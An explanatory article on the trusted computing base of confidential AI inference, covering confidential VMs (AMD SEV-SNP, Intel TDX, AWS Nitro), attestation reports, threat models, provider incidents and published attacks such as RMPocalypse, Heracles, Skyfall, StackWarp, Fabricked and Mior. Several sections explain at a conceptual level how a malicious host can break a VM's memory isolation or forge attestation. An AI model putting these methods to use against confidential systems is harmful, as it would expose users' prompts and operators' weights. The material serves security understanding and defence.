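# The trusted computing base of confidential AI inference

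## What a trusted computing base is and what confidential inference asks of it

Confidential inference means running an AI model on a server whose operator cannot read the data passing through it. The model runs inside a virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the server. The processor also signs a statement of what the virtual machine loaded, so that outsiders can check which software it is running. Confidential inference is a form of confidential computing, which aims to protect data while a computer is working on it.

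Companies have encrypted data on disk and on the network for years, but a prompt sits in memory in readable form once a model processes it, as Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on data without decrypting it, but in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. Some machine therefore has to hold the prompt unencrypted, along with the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers.

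Users have to rely on at least part of that machine. That part is the trusted computing base (TCB), which consists of all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break a stated security property.

### The idea and its history

In 1981, the computer scientist John Rushby used the idea of a trusted computing base for the core of an operating system plus the few programs allowed to override its access rules. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, widened it to "the totality of protection mechanisms" in a computer, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), by Butler Lampson and colleagues, defined it more loosely as a small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that "can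 misbehave without affecting security".

Which components belong to a TCB depends on the security property in question, so a list of trusted components is of little use unless it states what they are trusted to do. A web server is outside the operating system's TCB because the operating system's own protections still work if an attacker breaks into the web server. But the same web server is inside an online shop's TCB if the shop relies on it to keep customers from reading each other's orders.

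"Trusted" here means relied upon, which is different from "trustworthy", meaning deserving of that reliance. A clinic that sends patient notes to a model in a confidential virtual machine trusts the processor's firmware, even if nobody at the clinic has ever examined it, because the secrecy of the notes depends on it. If researchers publish a serious flaw in the firmware and the clinic keeps sending notes, it trusts the firmware as much as before, but with less reason. Engineers can seldom prove that the components they rely on are trustworthy. In 2009 researchers mathematically verified the code of seL4, an operating system kernel small enough for this to be possible, but the trusted computing base of an AI service is far larger.

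### Virtual machines, hashes and signatures

A virtual machine is a computer made by software. One physical server, the host, can run many of them, each with its own operating system and programs. The hypervisor is the host software that creates virtual machines, gives them memory and schedules their time on the processor. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor can read and change the memory of every virtual machine it runs, so the operator can too. In a confidential virtual machine, or confidential VM, the processor protects the machine's memory and register state from the host's software, including the hypervisor. AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Confidential VMs are one kind of trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated environment that can attest to what it runs. All of this depends on firmware, the low-level software that runs on a chip or starts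 a machine before any operating system loads.

Isolation alone tells an outsider nothing about what is inside. For that, confidential computing borrows two tools from cryptography.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 384 bits for the common function SHA-384. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of code or data taken as it loads. It identifies the software but doesn't show whether the software is safe, since a program with a hidden backdoor can be hashed like any other.

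A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder signed exactly those bytes. To know whose key it is, a verifier needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given company or chip. To check a processor's key, the verifier checks the manufacturer's signature on the key's certificate, then the signature on the certificate for the manufacturer's signing key, and so on up to a root key that the verifier already has and trusts. Anyone who copies a private key in this chain can forge everything below it. An attestation report contains the measurement of a confidential VM, signed with a key held in hardware.

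### The path of a prompt

A prompt starts in the program on the user's own device, which in a careful design sends nothing until it has checked the remote machine. jer and extro (2026), who make a journal application, describe in *confidential processing* how it uses a model hosted in Microsoft's cloud. The application first asks the remote machine for evidence. It checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement from a virtual trusted platform module (a component that records what the machine booted), and the graphics processor's own evidence against NVIDIA's root keys. It refuses processor firmware below a minimum version. The values it expects to find, called reference values, are compiled into the open-source release on the user's device, so the company cannot change them without visibly shipping everyone a new version.

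Once the checks pass, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the attested machine can decrypt it. The prompt then crosses the internet, sometimes through a gateway such as an app or a reseller. At the data centre, it stays encrypted as it passes through a network card, the host's operating system and the hypervisor.

Inside the confidential VM, the prompt first reaches the guest operating system. In the arrangement that *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes, a proxy then decrypts the prompt and passes it to the model server. The model server splits the text into tokens, the units a model works on, and sends them through a driver to the graphics processing unit (GPU). If the GPU supports confidential computing, the VM encrypts the data again before sending it to the GPU. The model's weights are already in GPU memory. They came from storage in encrypted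 form, and a key server released the decryption key only after checking the machine's report.

The GPU computes the answer token by token. The tokens return through the model server to the proxy, which encrypts them. The encrypted answer then travels back through the hypervisor, host, network and gateway to the user's device.

A component that carries only encrypted text can still be part of the TCB, depending on the details of the protocol. Miller reports that at Venice, a company that resells private inference, the key for encrypting the answer travelled in an unencrypted header, which Venice's own server rewrote on every request. An insider at Venice could have substituted another key and read the answers, so the server was part of the TCB for the secrecy of answers.

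### Three parties and what each refuses to take on trust

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the people around such a system into a model owner, a data owner and a service provider.

The model owner has trained or fine-tuned the model and wants to keep its weights and architecture secret from the other two parties. It asks for evidence that the program decrypting the weights is one it has authorised, because it will not accept the provider's word that staff cannot copy them.

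The data owner, usually the end user, wants to keep prompts and answers secret from both the service provider and the model owner. The provider supplies the machines and wants to show the data owner and the model owner that it cannot access their secrets. If the model owner builds the software that runs inside the TEE, the provider cannot be sure that the software has no function for leaking customers' data. If the provider builds it, the model owner has the same worry about the weights.

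Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the data owner's ability to verify the software as optional, which a user might not expect. A system without it may still process prompts confidentially, but the data owner then has to trust the model owner explicitly. This matters most where the model owner is also the provider, as when a developer serves its own model from its own data centre. If the model owner and the provider are separate firms, auditing the source code between them protects each against the other. That audit doesn't protect the user if they are the same firm, and only code open to outsiders helps.

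Everyone in the arrangement relies on the chip manufacturers. One goal of *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposed framework for confidential serving, is a root of trust that users can verify independently of the service operator. Users would then not have to take the operator's word, but they would still have to trust the manufacturer. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* says users must also trust third-party network operators and abuse-monitoring systems, and concludes that private AI clouds offer no true guarantee of the kind end-to-end encryption gives.

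### Deployment integrity and confidentiality

Deployment integrity means that the model, code and settings serving requests are the ones the operator says they are, unaltered. It can fail without confidentiality failing, and vice versa, though people often discuss the two together.

Suppose a lawyer sends a draft contract to a service that advertises a particular large model. The encryption holds and nobody reads the draft, but to save money the operator has loaded a smaller model, or a copy of the advertised one with changed weights. The lawyer therefore gets advice from a model they didn't choose. Now suppose the service runs exactly the advertised model and settings, but a flaw in the GPU's isolation lets someone on the host read the GPU's memory. The contract then leaks, even though the answer comes from the right model.

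The distinction affects what an attestation report must cover. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program inside the TEE be a generic loader that contains no secrets and works with many different models. A measurement of such a loader can support a claim about confidentiality because it identifies the code that handles the prompt. It does not identify the model, so an operator who wants to prove deployment integrity must also tie the weights and settings to the report.

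Confidentiality and integrity partly depend on each other. Altered code can send prompts elsewhere, so confidentiality depends on the integrity of the code. Integrity also depends on keeping the attestation key, which signs reports, secret. A thief who copies the key can vouch for a machine running any model and any software.

### The attacker in the standard threat model

Confidential computing assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume this includes every machine in the service, even the host that runs the TEE, as well as the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. An outside hacker or a corrupt employee could gain this control. The operator has it from the start, which is why each party treats the others as potential attackers.

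Against this opponent, the design aims to protect the integrity of the code and the confidentiality of the data inside the TEE. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose wording Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, says access by the platform's operator should be "not an economically or logically viable attack during execution". This is a weaker promise than making access impossible. People can disagree about how much money, skill or physical access an attack takes, and the answer can change when someone builds a cheaper tool.

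Confidential inference does not promise availability. The host can stop scheduling the virtual machine, cut its network connection or delete its storage, and encryption cannot prevent that. A good client can turn an attack into an outage. The journal application that jer and extro describe sends nothing if any check fails, and it has no fallback to a less protected service.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks to such a system into two groups. Systemic risks are inherent in the confidential computing components, while introduced risks come from how a team designs, builds or configures its service on top of them.

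| Part of the system | Systemic risk | Introduced risk |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the TEE | A hardware or hypervisor flaw exposes memory | The team allows the TEE to run in debug mode |
| GPU | A flaw in its firmware, driver or memory isolation | The software fails to switch on the GPU's protections |
| Keys and cryptography | An attacker steals a signing key or breaks an algorithm | A policy releases the decryption key to something other than the TEE |
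| Supply chain | A vendor ships tampered hardware or code | Malware on the build machine adds code to the image |

Operators can do little about systemic risks except follow disclosures and install patches promptly, although for the most dangerous models the research organisation RAND recommends a team that looks for unknown flaws in the components. Operators can reduce introduced risks through security reviews and by hiring people to attack the service.

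Incidents in November 2026 fell in the second group. Miller reports that a breached server at Phala, a company that runs only TEE-based inference, was operating in a developer bypass mode. At NEAR AI, another such provider, the flaw was inside the TEE. The company served models with SGLang, an open-source program, and had never set the password that protects SGLang's administrative routes. A bug in NEAR AI's own proxy let an outsider reach one of those routes and run malicious code. NEAR AI's hardware worked as intended, but measuring the vulnerable software correctly would not have fixed it.

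### Why the size of the base matters

A security claim that rests on a TCB holds only if every part of the base that it depends on holds. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a base has ten parts, that each is sound with probability 0.99, and that they fail independently. The probability that all ten are sound is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

With fifty such parts, the probability that all are sound drops to about 0.61. These numbers are invented. The parts' failures may well not be independent, since one manufacturer may supply several parts and repeat the same mistake in each, but this has a limited effect here. The probability that all ten parts are sound lies between 0.90 and 0.99 however their failures are correlated. A deliberate attacker is a bigger complication, because an attacker looks for the weakest part.

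The arithmetic is a reason to keep the base small, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a summary of its early research, describes a design that does so. Most of the inference server stays outside the base, where engineers can change it often without endangering secrets. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the data, passes it to the AI chip and encrypts the results. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires review by several engineers.

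The design keeps some software out of the trusted computing base but requires trust in other components. Anthropic wrote that the features for sharing encrypted host memory with an AI chip were not yet well established, and that it would meanwhile rely on its compute providers for physical security and for the hypervisor. The hypervisor is therefore part of the trusted computing base, although most confidential VM designs treat it as hostile. The server that first receives each request is also part of the base, because it decrypts the prompt to turn it into tokens.

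### Who uses confidential inference in late 2026

Apple, Google and Meta all have versions of confidential inference in production, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice use it to distinguish themselves, but their market share is small. Miller puts Phala's traffic from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests among model providers, at 40 to 75 billion tokens a day before the November breach, out of roughly 25 trillion that OpenRouter handles. In September 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for single customers. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to open the full serving software to independent auditors.

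OpenAI followed on 25 November, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers was testing Private Inference. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026), the product processes prompts in isolated hardware that customers can verify. iFeng's technology desk (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* that it was still in alpha testing and had no published price.

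Developers want confidential inference partly to protect model weights from theft. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models whose theft would be most dangerous. Customers worry more about what data providers keep. A lawsuit by the *New York Times* compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats, and Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for businesses using two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Some privacy advocates doubt that TEEs are adequate for every use. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation measure TEEs against the standard of end-to-end encrypted messaging, where only the participants can read a conversation, in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*.

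Retention rules exist largely because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. OpenAI previewed its response, Private Safety Processing, in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and sells it alongside Private Inference. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the content on its own systems, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. When the systems flag something, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert and may share the content to appeal. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. The scheme covers eligible business and API customers but not consumer ChatGPT plans,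 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and Miller cites one among the forerunners of the November pilot. The August announcement covers storage, keys and alerts but doesn't mention confidential computing. Customer-held keys protect stored content, but the automated review still has to read that content somewhere. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues for using confidential computing and remote attestation to support safety checks of this kind. With or without them, a program that reads prompts to look for misuse is part of the TCB for confidentiality, because a fault in it could leak those prompts.

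## How the processor isolates a virtual machine from its host

The hypervisor still allocates memory for a confidential VM (the guest), pauses and resumes it, delivers its interrupts and runs its devices. SEV-SNP and TDX have to let the hypervisor do this without letting it read the guest's private memory or change that memory unnoticed.

### Keys, encrypted memory and saved registers in SEV-SNP

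SEV-SNP depends on the AMD Secure Processor, a second, much smaller processor on the same chip as the main cores. Many papers call it by its older name, the Platform Security Processor or PSP. It runs its own firmware and starts before the main cores. As Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the Secure Processor uses a hardware random number generator to create a new encryption key for each confidential VM, so two VMs started from the same image have different keys. It loads each key into the memory controller, the circuit between the chip and the memory modules, over a connection that the hypervisor cannot reach.

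The memory controller encrypts data as it leaves the processor for the memory modules. The data is unencrypted while it is in the processor's registers and caches. Each memory request carries a number identifying the VM it came from, which the controller uses to select the key. The encryption also depends on the physical address, so the same data stored at two addresses produces two different ciphertexts.

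The guest can mark some pages (4-kilobyte blocks of memory) as shared with the host. It needs shared pages because most network cards and disks cannot use the guest's key. A prompt from the internet therefore arrives in a shared page first, where only its network encryption protects it. The guest copies the prompt into private memory before decrypting it.

Registers need separate protection. They hold the values the processor is working on, which may include part of a cryptographic key, and the processor saves them to memory whenever the hypervisor takes over from the guest. AMD's first version of the technology, SEV, saved them unencrypted. Its successor, SEV-ES, encrypted them with the guest's key, and SEV-SNP also stops the hypervisor from overwriting the saved copy.

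The hypervisor can no longer read the guest's registers to see what the guest needs, which makes it harder for the two to cooperate. The guest's software instead writes each request to a page it shares with the hypervisor and has to check the reply. For example, if it asks which features the processor has, it compares the answer with a list in its measured launch image.

### Why encryption does not stop a page swap

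The hypervisor keeps page tables that translate each address the guest treats as physical into the host address where the data is stored. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can edit these tables.

*RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) gives an example of what this makes possible. A program in the guest has a function called auth, which checks a user's credentials and returns 0 if they are valid. Another function, dummy, is on a different page and always returns 0.

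| Function | Guest address | Host address |
|---|---|---|
| auth | 0x1000 | 0x8000 |
| dummy | 0x2000 | 0x9000 |

An attacker without valid credentials can gain access by editing the page tables so that guest address 0x1000 leads to host address 0x9000. The next time the program calls auth, the processor fetches the page containing dummy. That page decrypts correctly because it was encrypted with the guest's key for that host address. The program runs dummy, gets 0 and grants access. SEV-ES had no defence against this remapping. The attacker can't simply overwrite auth with new code, because they lack the key and anything they write will decrypt to random bytes.

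SEV-SNP adds the Reverse Map Table, which has a 16-byte entry for every page of host memory. Each entry records which VM owns the page, the guest address where it belongs and whether the guest has accepted it. The processor checks the entry whenever the guest reads or writes private memory. In the example, the entry for 0x9000 records guest address 0x2000, but the program accessed 0x1000, so the processor raises a fault instead of running dummy.

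The attacker can also try to change the entry. The hypervisor has an instruction for reassigning pages, which it needs to manage memory, and the attacker could use it to assign 0x9000 to guest address 0x1000 so that the owner and address match. However, the hardware clears the "accepted" mark on every reassignment, and only the guest can set it again. When the program next calls auth, the guest receives an exception for an address it has already accepted. Asad and colleagues point out that this can only happen if the hypervisor has changed the page behind that address, and that the guest should shut down. If the guest kernel accepted the address again, the attacker could switch between the two pages at will. The protection therefore depends partly on a correctly written guest kernel.

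The table also stops the hypervisor from writing directly to the guest's pages, so host software cannot put old ciphertext back. It does not protect the memory bus, where a device like the one in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) can discard writes so that the guest reads stale data.

### Intel TDX and AWS Nitro

Intel uses software called the TDX module for much of this isolation. The module runs on the main cores in a processor mode called Secure Arbitration Mode (SEAM), which the hypervisor can enter only through a dedicated instruction. The hypervisor must call the module to create, run or delete a confidential VM, which Intel calls a trust domain. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) describes how SEAM separates the VM's memory and execution from the host, while the memory controller encrypts each VM's memory with a separate key.

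As with SEV-SNP, a guest has private and shared memory. The module keeps the page tables for private memory, and the hypervisor can only request changes to them, so it cannot make the swap in the example by editing a table. Before returning control to the hypervisor, the module saves the contents of the guest's registers in protected memory and clears the registers.

AMD and Intel also handle motherboard firmware differently. This firmware, called UEFI or BIOS, sets up the routes that data takes across the chip, and both companies treat it as untrusted. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) report that AMD lets the motherboard vendor program many of these routes and then has the secure processor check them, while Intel supplies signed software for the purpose. They wanted to test both, but Intel's checks were proprietary and undocumented, so they studied AMD's. Researchers have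 published a series of attacks on AMD's start-up process, but this is weak evidence that Intel's is safer, since AMD's is easier to study.

AWS Nitro Enclaves instead let a customer split an isolated virtual machine off from one of its own cloud servers. Amazon's hypervisor and custom hardware keep the two apart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say Amazon designed the Nitro System to prevent any access by Amazon's operators and guarantees this in its service terms. They also say outsiders can find such restrictions difficult to verify, although a third party has reviewed Amazon's.

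SEV-SNP is meant to protect a guest even if the cloud provider installs a malicious hypervisor. Nitro cannot do this, because its hypervisor enforces the isolation. Nitro customers rely on Amazon's engineering and internal controls, and no separate chip maker vouches for them. This may be acceptable to a model owner who relies on Amazon anyway. SEV-SNP customers also trust the cloud provider not to attack the hardware physically, even though they do not trust it to run the hypervisor.

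| Design | What it trusts | What it removes from trust |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | AMD's chip, microcode, secure-processor firmware and key management; whoever physically holds the server; the guest's software | The hypervisor, host operating system, motherboard firmware, management tools and other customers |
| Intel TDX | Intel's chip, microcode, TDX module and attestation software; whoever physically holds the server; the guest's software | The same host software and other customers |
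| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Amazon's hypervisor, hardware, firmware and data centres; the processor; the enclave's software | Individual Amazon operators, other customers, and the customer's own server and administrators |

### What the host can still learn

An attacker who controls the hypervisor can learn a good deal about a guest's activity without reading its memory. They can mark a page as absent and wait for the guest to access it. The resulting fault reveals which page the guest tried to access, but not its contents, and repeating this produces a trace of the guest's activity. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) uses such page faults and pauses to recover the code of programs running inside SEV-SNP guests. The SEV-Step technique goes further by stepping through the guest's execution in very small increments.

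The processor's cache also leaks information, because the guest and the hypervisor share parts of it. Data in the cache arrives faster than data from memory, so the hypervisor can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts of the cache the guest has used. This could matter for AI inference because a tokenizer looks up pieces of the prompt in a vocabulary, so the memory it reads depends on the prompt.

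AMD leaves it to guest software to prevent these leaks. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, a response to one group of researchers, says their techniques fall outside the SEV-SNP threat model. It advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secrets, and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), a response to a study of side channels in Intel TDX, repeats the advice. Cryptographic libraries often follow it, but rewriting a tokenizer and a model server this way would be a much larger job. A program with no bug in the usual sense can therefore leak a prompt through its pattern of memory use.

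AMD has dealt with the ciphertext side channel in hardware. The encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address always gives the same ciphertext. If a program keeps a yes-or-no flag alone in one block of memory, the block's ciphertext alternates between two values, and the hypervisor can detect each change without breaking the encryption. Newer AMD chips offer ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. The feature is optional, but a guest can refuse to start without it, and the attestation report shows whether it is on.

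The hypervisor also controls interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop what it is doing and respond to an event. A malicious hypervisor could send an interrupt when the guest's code does not expect one and cause an error. SEV-SNP has an optional mode that lets the hypervisor send only one generic signal that something has happened, and newer chips let the guest list the interrupts it will accept. Neither feature stops the hypervisor from delaying a signal. According to Asad and colleagues, the attestation report doesn't directly cover the newer feature, so a remote user cannot confirm from the report alone that it is on.

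### Software attacks that leak secrets

Side channels usually give an attacker hints about secrets, but several attacks published in 2025 and 2026 recovered the secrets using only software on the host.

*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) describes an attack that exploits the commands a hypervisor uses to move encrypted guest pages in memory. The encryption depends on a page's address, so the hardware re-encrypts a page each time it moves, and it does so deterministically. By moving pages to chosen locations, the hypervisor can test guesses about a block of guest memory against its ciphertext. The researchers used this method to recover kernel memory, cryptographic keys and passwords, and to hijack a web session. The method relies on comparing ciphertexts, so ciphertext hiding blocks it on chips that have the feature.

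The Skyfall attack, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, reads data left behind in the processor's cache. The hypervisor makes a guest fail to start after the processor has loaded part of the guest's saved state into the cache. The processor doesn't clear this data after the failure. To save time, AMD's cache uses a short hash of an address to predict where the data is stored. According to *SKYFALL*, an attacker can choose another address with the same hash and use it to sample the guest's data.

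The team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test VM, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). To make this easier, they changed the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, but they say a real attacker could use SEV-Step to reach the same moment. AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August and planned to send the platform firmware to server makers in November.

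Neither attack changes what the guest runs, so the stated model can keep answering while an attacker reads the prompts. But an attacker who steals the private key that the guest uses for its connections could impersonate the guest from another machine running a different model.

### Software attacks that alter execution

The StackWarp attack changes a guest's behaviour from outside the virtual machine. Many servers run two threads on each processor core, and an attacker on one thread can change a setting that the other also depends on. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues used this shared setting to shift the guest's stack pointer, the register that tracks where a program keeps its return addresses and local variables. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack could bypass password checks, run code in the guest's kernel and recover an RSA private key from a single faulty signature.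 AMD released microcode fixes in July and October 2025.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw only 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 on another. The scale gives attacks a lower score if they require administrator rights, which is misleading for confidential computing because the attacker in its threat model already has those rights.

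The most damaging series of attacks has targeted the Reverse Map Table while the server is setting it up. On a server with 4 tebibytes of memory, the table takes up 16 gibibytes, which is far too much to keep on the chip, so AMD stores it in ordinary memory. Once the table exists, its own entries protect it from the hypervisor. During set-up, the secure processor has to block the main cores from that memory by other means.

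Schlüter and Shinde found a gap in this protection. Their attack, RMPocalypse, leaves a write to the table waiting in a core's cache while the secure processor blocks access to the memory. When the set-up ends and the secure processor lifts the block, the write goes through because the core treats anything already in its cache as having passed its checks. A single 8-byte write is enough to disable the table's protection of itself, and the attack worked on all three processor generations that support SEV-SNP.

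With the table under their control, the researchers could put a running guest into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read and write all of its memory. The debug setting is one bit in an encrypted page. They could not choose what the page would decrypt to, but each change they made to the ciphertext had a 50% chance of flipping the bit. The probability of success within ten tries is therefore:

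1 − (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Ten tries take at most 7.2 milliseconds. A user who checked the guest's report beforehand would have seen debug mode switched off. Copying the encrypted measurement of a harmless VM into the record of a malicious one also caused the secure processor to sign a report describing the harmless image. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD released fixes in October 2025.

Fabricked corrupts the same table by using malicious motherboard firmware to change the routing rules on the chip, so the secure processor's writes to the table never reach memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the November and December 2025 fixes for its server processors and the minimum version numbers a verifier should require. In June 2026, *Staleus* (2026) gave attackers read and write access to a fully attested guest by making the secure processor and the main cores read different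 contents from the same memory.

Mior followed in November. It sends the secure processor's writes to a graphics card that the attacker controls. The researchers believe the secure processor reads the values back to check them, and the card can return the expected values. The server then starts normally with part of the real table unprotected. The attack switched on debugging in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding on, and it also forged reports. According to The Hacker News, the attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card, which an AI server usually has. The team tested one Zen 5 processor and considers the two previous generations potentially affected. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August and planned to send the full platform update to server makers in December.

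These attacks are worse for deployment integrity than the leaks. On a vulnerable server, a report with a genuine AMD signature can name the approved software while the operator runs something else. Installing the fix for one attack has not ruled out the next. Mior describes its flaw as separate from Fabricked and from the fix for it.

### Does a confidential VM shrink the trusted computing base?

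Vendors often present a smaller trusted computing base as the main benefit of confidential VMs. Whether this is true depends on what one counts.

Isolating the virtual machine removes many people and organisations from the trusted computing base. The base no longer includes the hypervisor, the host operating system, the provider's management and monitoring tools, or any employee with administrator access to them. It also excludes other customers on the same server, even if one of them takes over the hypervisor. When a hospital sends patient records to a hosted model, many of the people who could otherwise have read them no longer can.

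Asad and colleagues write that SEV-SNP replaces trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one". A mistake by one cloud provider affects that provider's customers, but a mistake by AMD can affect every cloud that uses the same chips, as RMPocalypse did. Flaws in the secure processor's firmware can be just as serious. For example, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation on an older generation of AMD processors.

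Distrusting a component also leaves the trusted components with more to check. AMD's threat model treats the motherboard firmware as untrusted, but that firmware still configures the chip, so the secure processor has to catch every dangerous setting. Fabricked and Mior succeeded because the secure processor missed some. The operator has to install AMD's fixes, even though the design treats the operator as a possible attacker. Users are protected from an operator who doesn't install them only if they check the version numbers in the attestation report and reject old ones.

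The reduction in the trusted computing base is least convincing when measured by the amount of code, because a confidential VM contains a whole guest operating system, usually Linux, along with the drivers and libraries that the model server needs. Memory encryption does not help if an attacker can exploit a flaw in any of this code through a network request, as the breach at NEAR AI showed. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program and leaves the operating system outside the trusted computing base, but developers have to adapt their software to it. Confidential VMs became popular partly because they include a full operating system, which lets existing software run with few changes.

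SEV-SNP can protect some of a guest's secrets even if an attacker takes over its Linux kernel. It has four privilege levels, so a small security module can run at the highest level while Linux runs at a lower one. The attacker then cannot read the module's memory, which may hold the keys of a virtual trusted platform module. The attacker can still read the prompts, because Linux handles them. Some deployments omit the security module and run Linux at the highest level because it is simpler.

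## How an attestation report is made and why it rests on the hardware

Users of a confidential VM cannot inspect what it is running, because the protections that block the host also block users. They rely on a report that the server's processor produces and signs. On AMD servers, the secure processor begins work on this report by hashing the guest's memory as the hypervisor loads it, before the guest runs its first instruction.

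### Building the launch digest

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) divides a launch into three stages. The hypervisor first gives the secure processor the guest's policy, the permissions and requirements that nobody can change later. It then hands over the guest's initial memory one page at a time. For each page, the secure processor updates a running hash called the launch digest and encrypts the page with the guest's key. When the hypervisor ends the launch, the secure processor fixes the digest as the guest's measurement. The guest can run only after this step.

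Each update hashes a 112-byte record:

new digest = SHA-384(previous digest, hash of the page's contents, page type, permissions, guest address)

The record also contains its own length and a flag for migration. The digest starts at zero. If the hypervisor uses 2-megabyte pages, the secure processor hashes each one as 512 ordinary pages, so page size doesn't affect the digest.

Most pages are normal pages, which the secure processor hashes in full. It also hashes a page containing the guest's initial register values, including the address of the first instruction. Without that page in the digest, an attacker could load the expected code but start it at a different instruction.

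For four other page types, the record contains zero instead of a hash of the contents: pages of zeroes, pages that the launch leaves unmeasured, the page listing the processor's features, and a page of keys that the guest uses to contact the secure processor. The keys are random, so hashing them would give a different digest at every launch. The hypervisor cannot hide altered kernel code by labelling its page "unmeasured", because the label is part of the record and would change the digest.

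### A three-page example

A toy hash makes the effect of the chain easy to see. Suppose a guest has only three pages, and a single number represents each page's contents: 20 for the firmware at address 1, 41 for the kernel at address 2, and 9 for the start-up files at address 3. In place of SHA-384, use this rule, where "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101:

new digest = (5 × previous digest + 3 × contents + address) mod 101

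The firmware gives 0 + 60 + 1 = 61. The kernel gives 305 + 123 + 2 = 430, which leaves a remainder of 26. The start-up files give 130 + 27 + 3 = 160, which leaves a remainder of 59, the final digest.

| Launch | After one page | After two pages | Final digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61 | 26 | 59 |
| Kernel contents changed from 41 to 42 | 61 | 29 | 74 |
| Start-up files loaded before the kernel | 61 | 32 | 83 |
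| Kernel placed at address 4 | 61 | 28 | 69 |

Every change alters the result, even one that leaves the contents of all three pages correct. But an attacker who has changed the kernel to 42 can easily cheat the toy rule by also changing the start-up files from 9 to 4, which brings the final digest back to 59. With SHA-384, nobody knows how to find a page that cancels out a change in this way.

### What the report contains

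A running guest can request a report at any time. According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, a program in the guest calls the kernel, which requests the report from the secure processor's firmware. The hypervisor carries the messages, but the guest and the secure processor encrypt and number them. The hypervisor can therefore block a request, but it cannot read one, or alter or replay one without being detected.

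The report is 1,184 bytes long, and the signature covers the first 672. Not all of those bytes come from the secure processor.

| Field | Contents | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The final launch digest | The secure processor computes it |
| Guest policy | Permissions and requirements, including the debug bit | The hypervisor passes it in at launch, and the secure processor enforces it |
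| Platform information | Whether features such as ciphertext hiding are on | The secure processor |
| Firmware versions | Security version numbers for the secure processor's firmware and the microcode | The secure processor, although the hypervisor can have it report an older set |
| Chip identity | A number unique to the chip, which the host can blank out | The secure processor |
| Report data | 64 bytes of any content | The guest |
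| Host data | 32 bytes of any content | The hypervisor |

A verifier must check the guest's policy as well as its launch measurement. The measurement covers the guest's pages but not the policy, which contains the debug bit, so the approved image has the same measurement whether debugging is on or off.

The policy can also require protections such as ciphertext hiding. A newer policy bit forbids the hypervisor from relocating the guest's pages. Asad and colleagues say AMD added this bit after researchers used relocation to learn about guest data.

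Another policy bit permits a migration agent, a second confidential VM that can move the guest to another server. AMD counts the agent as part of the guest's trusted computing base. The guest's report includes the agent's identifier, and a careful verifier also asks for the agent's own report.

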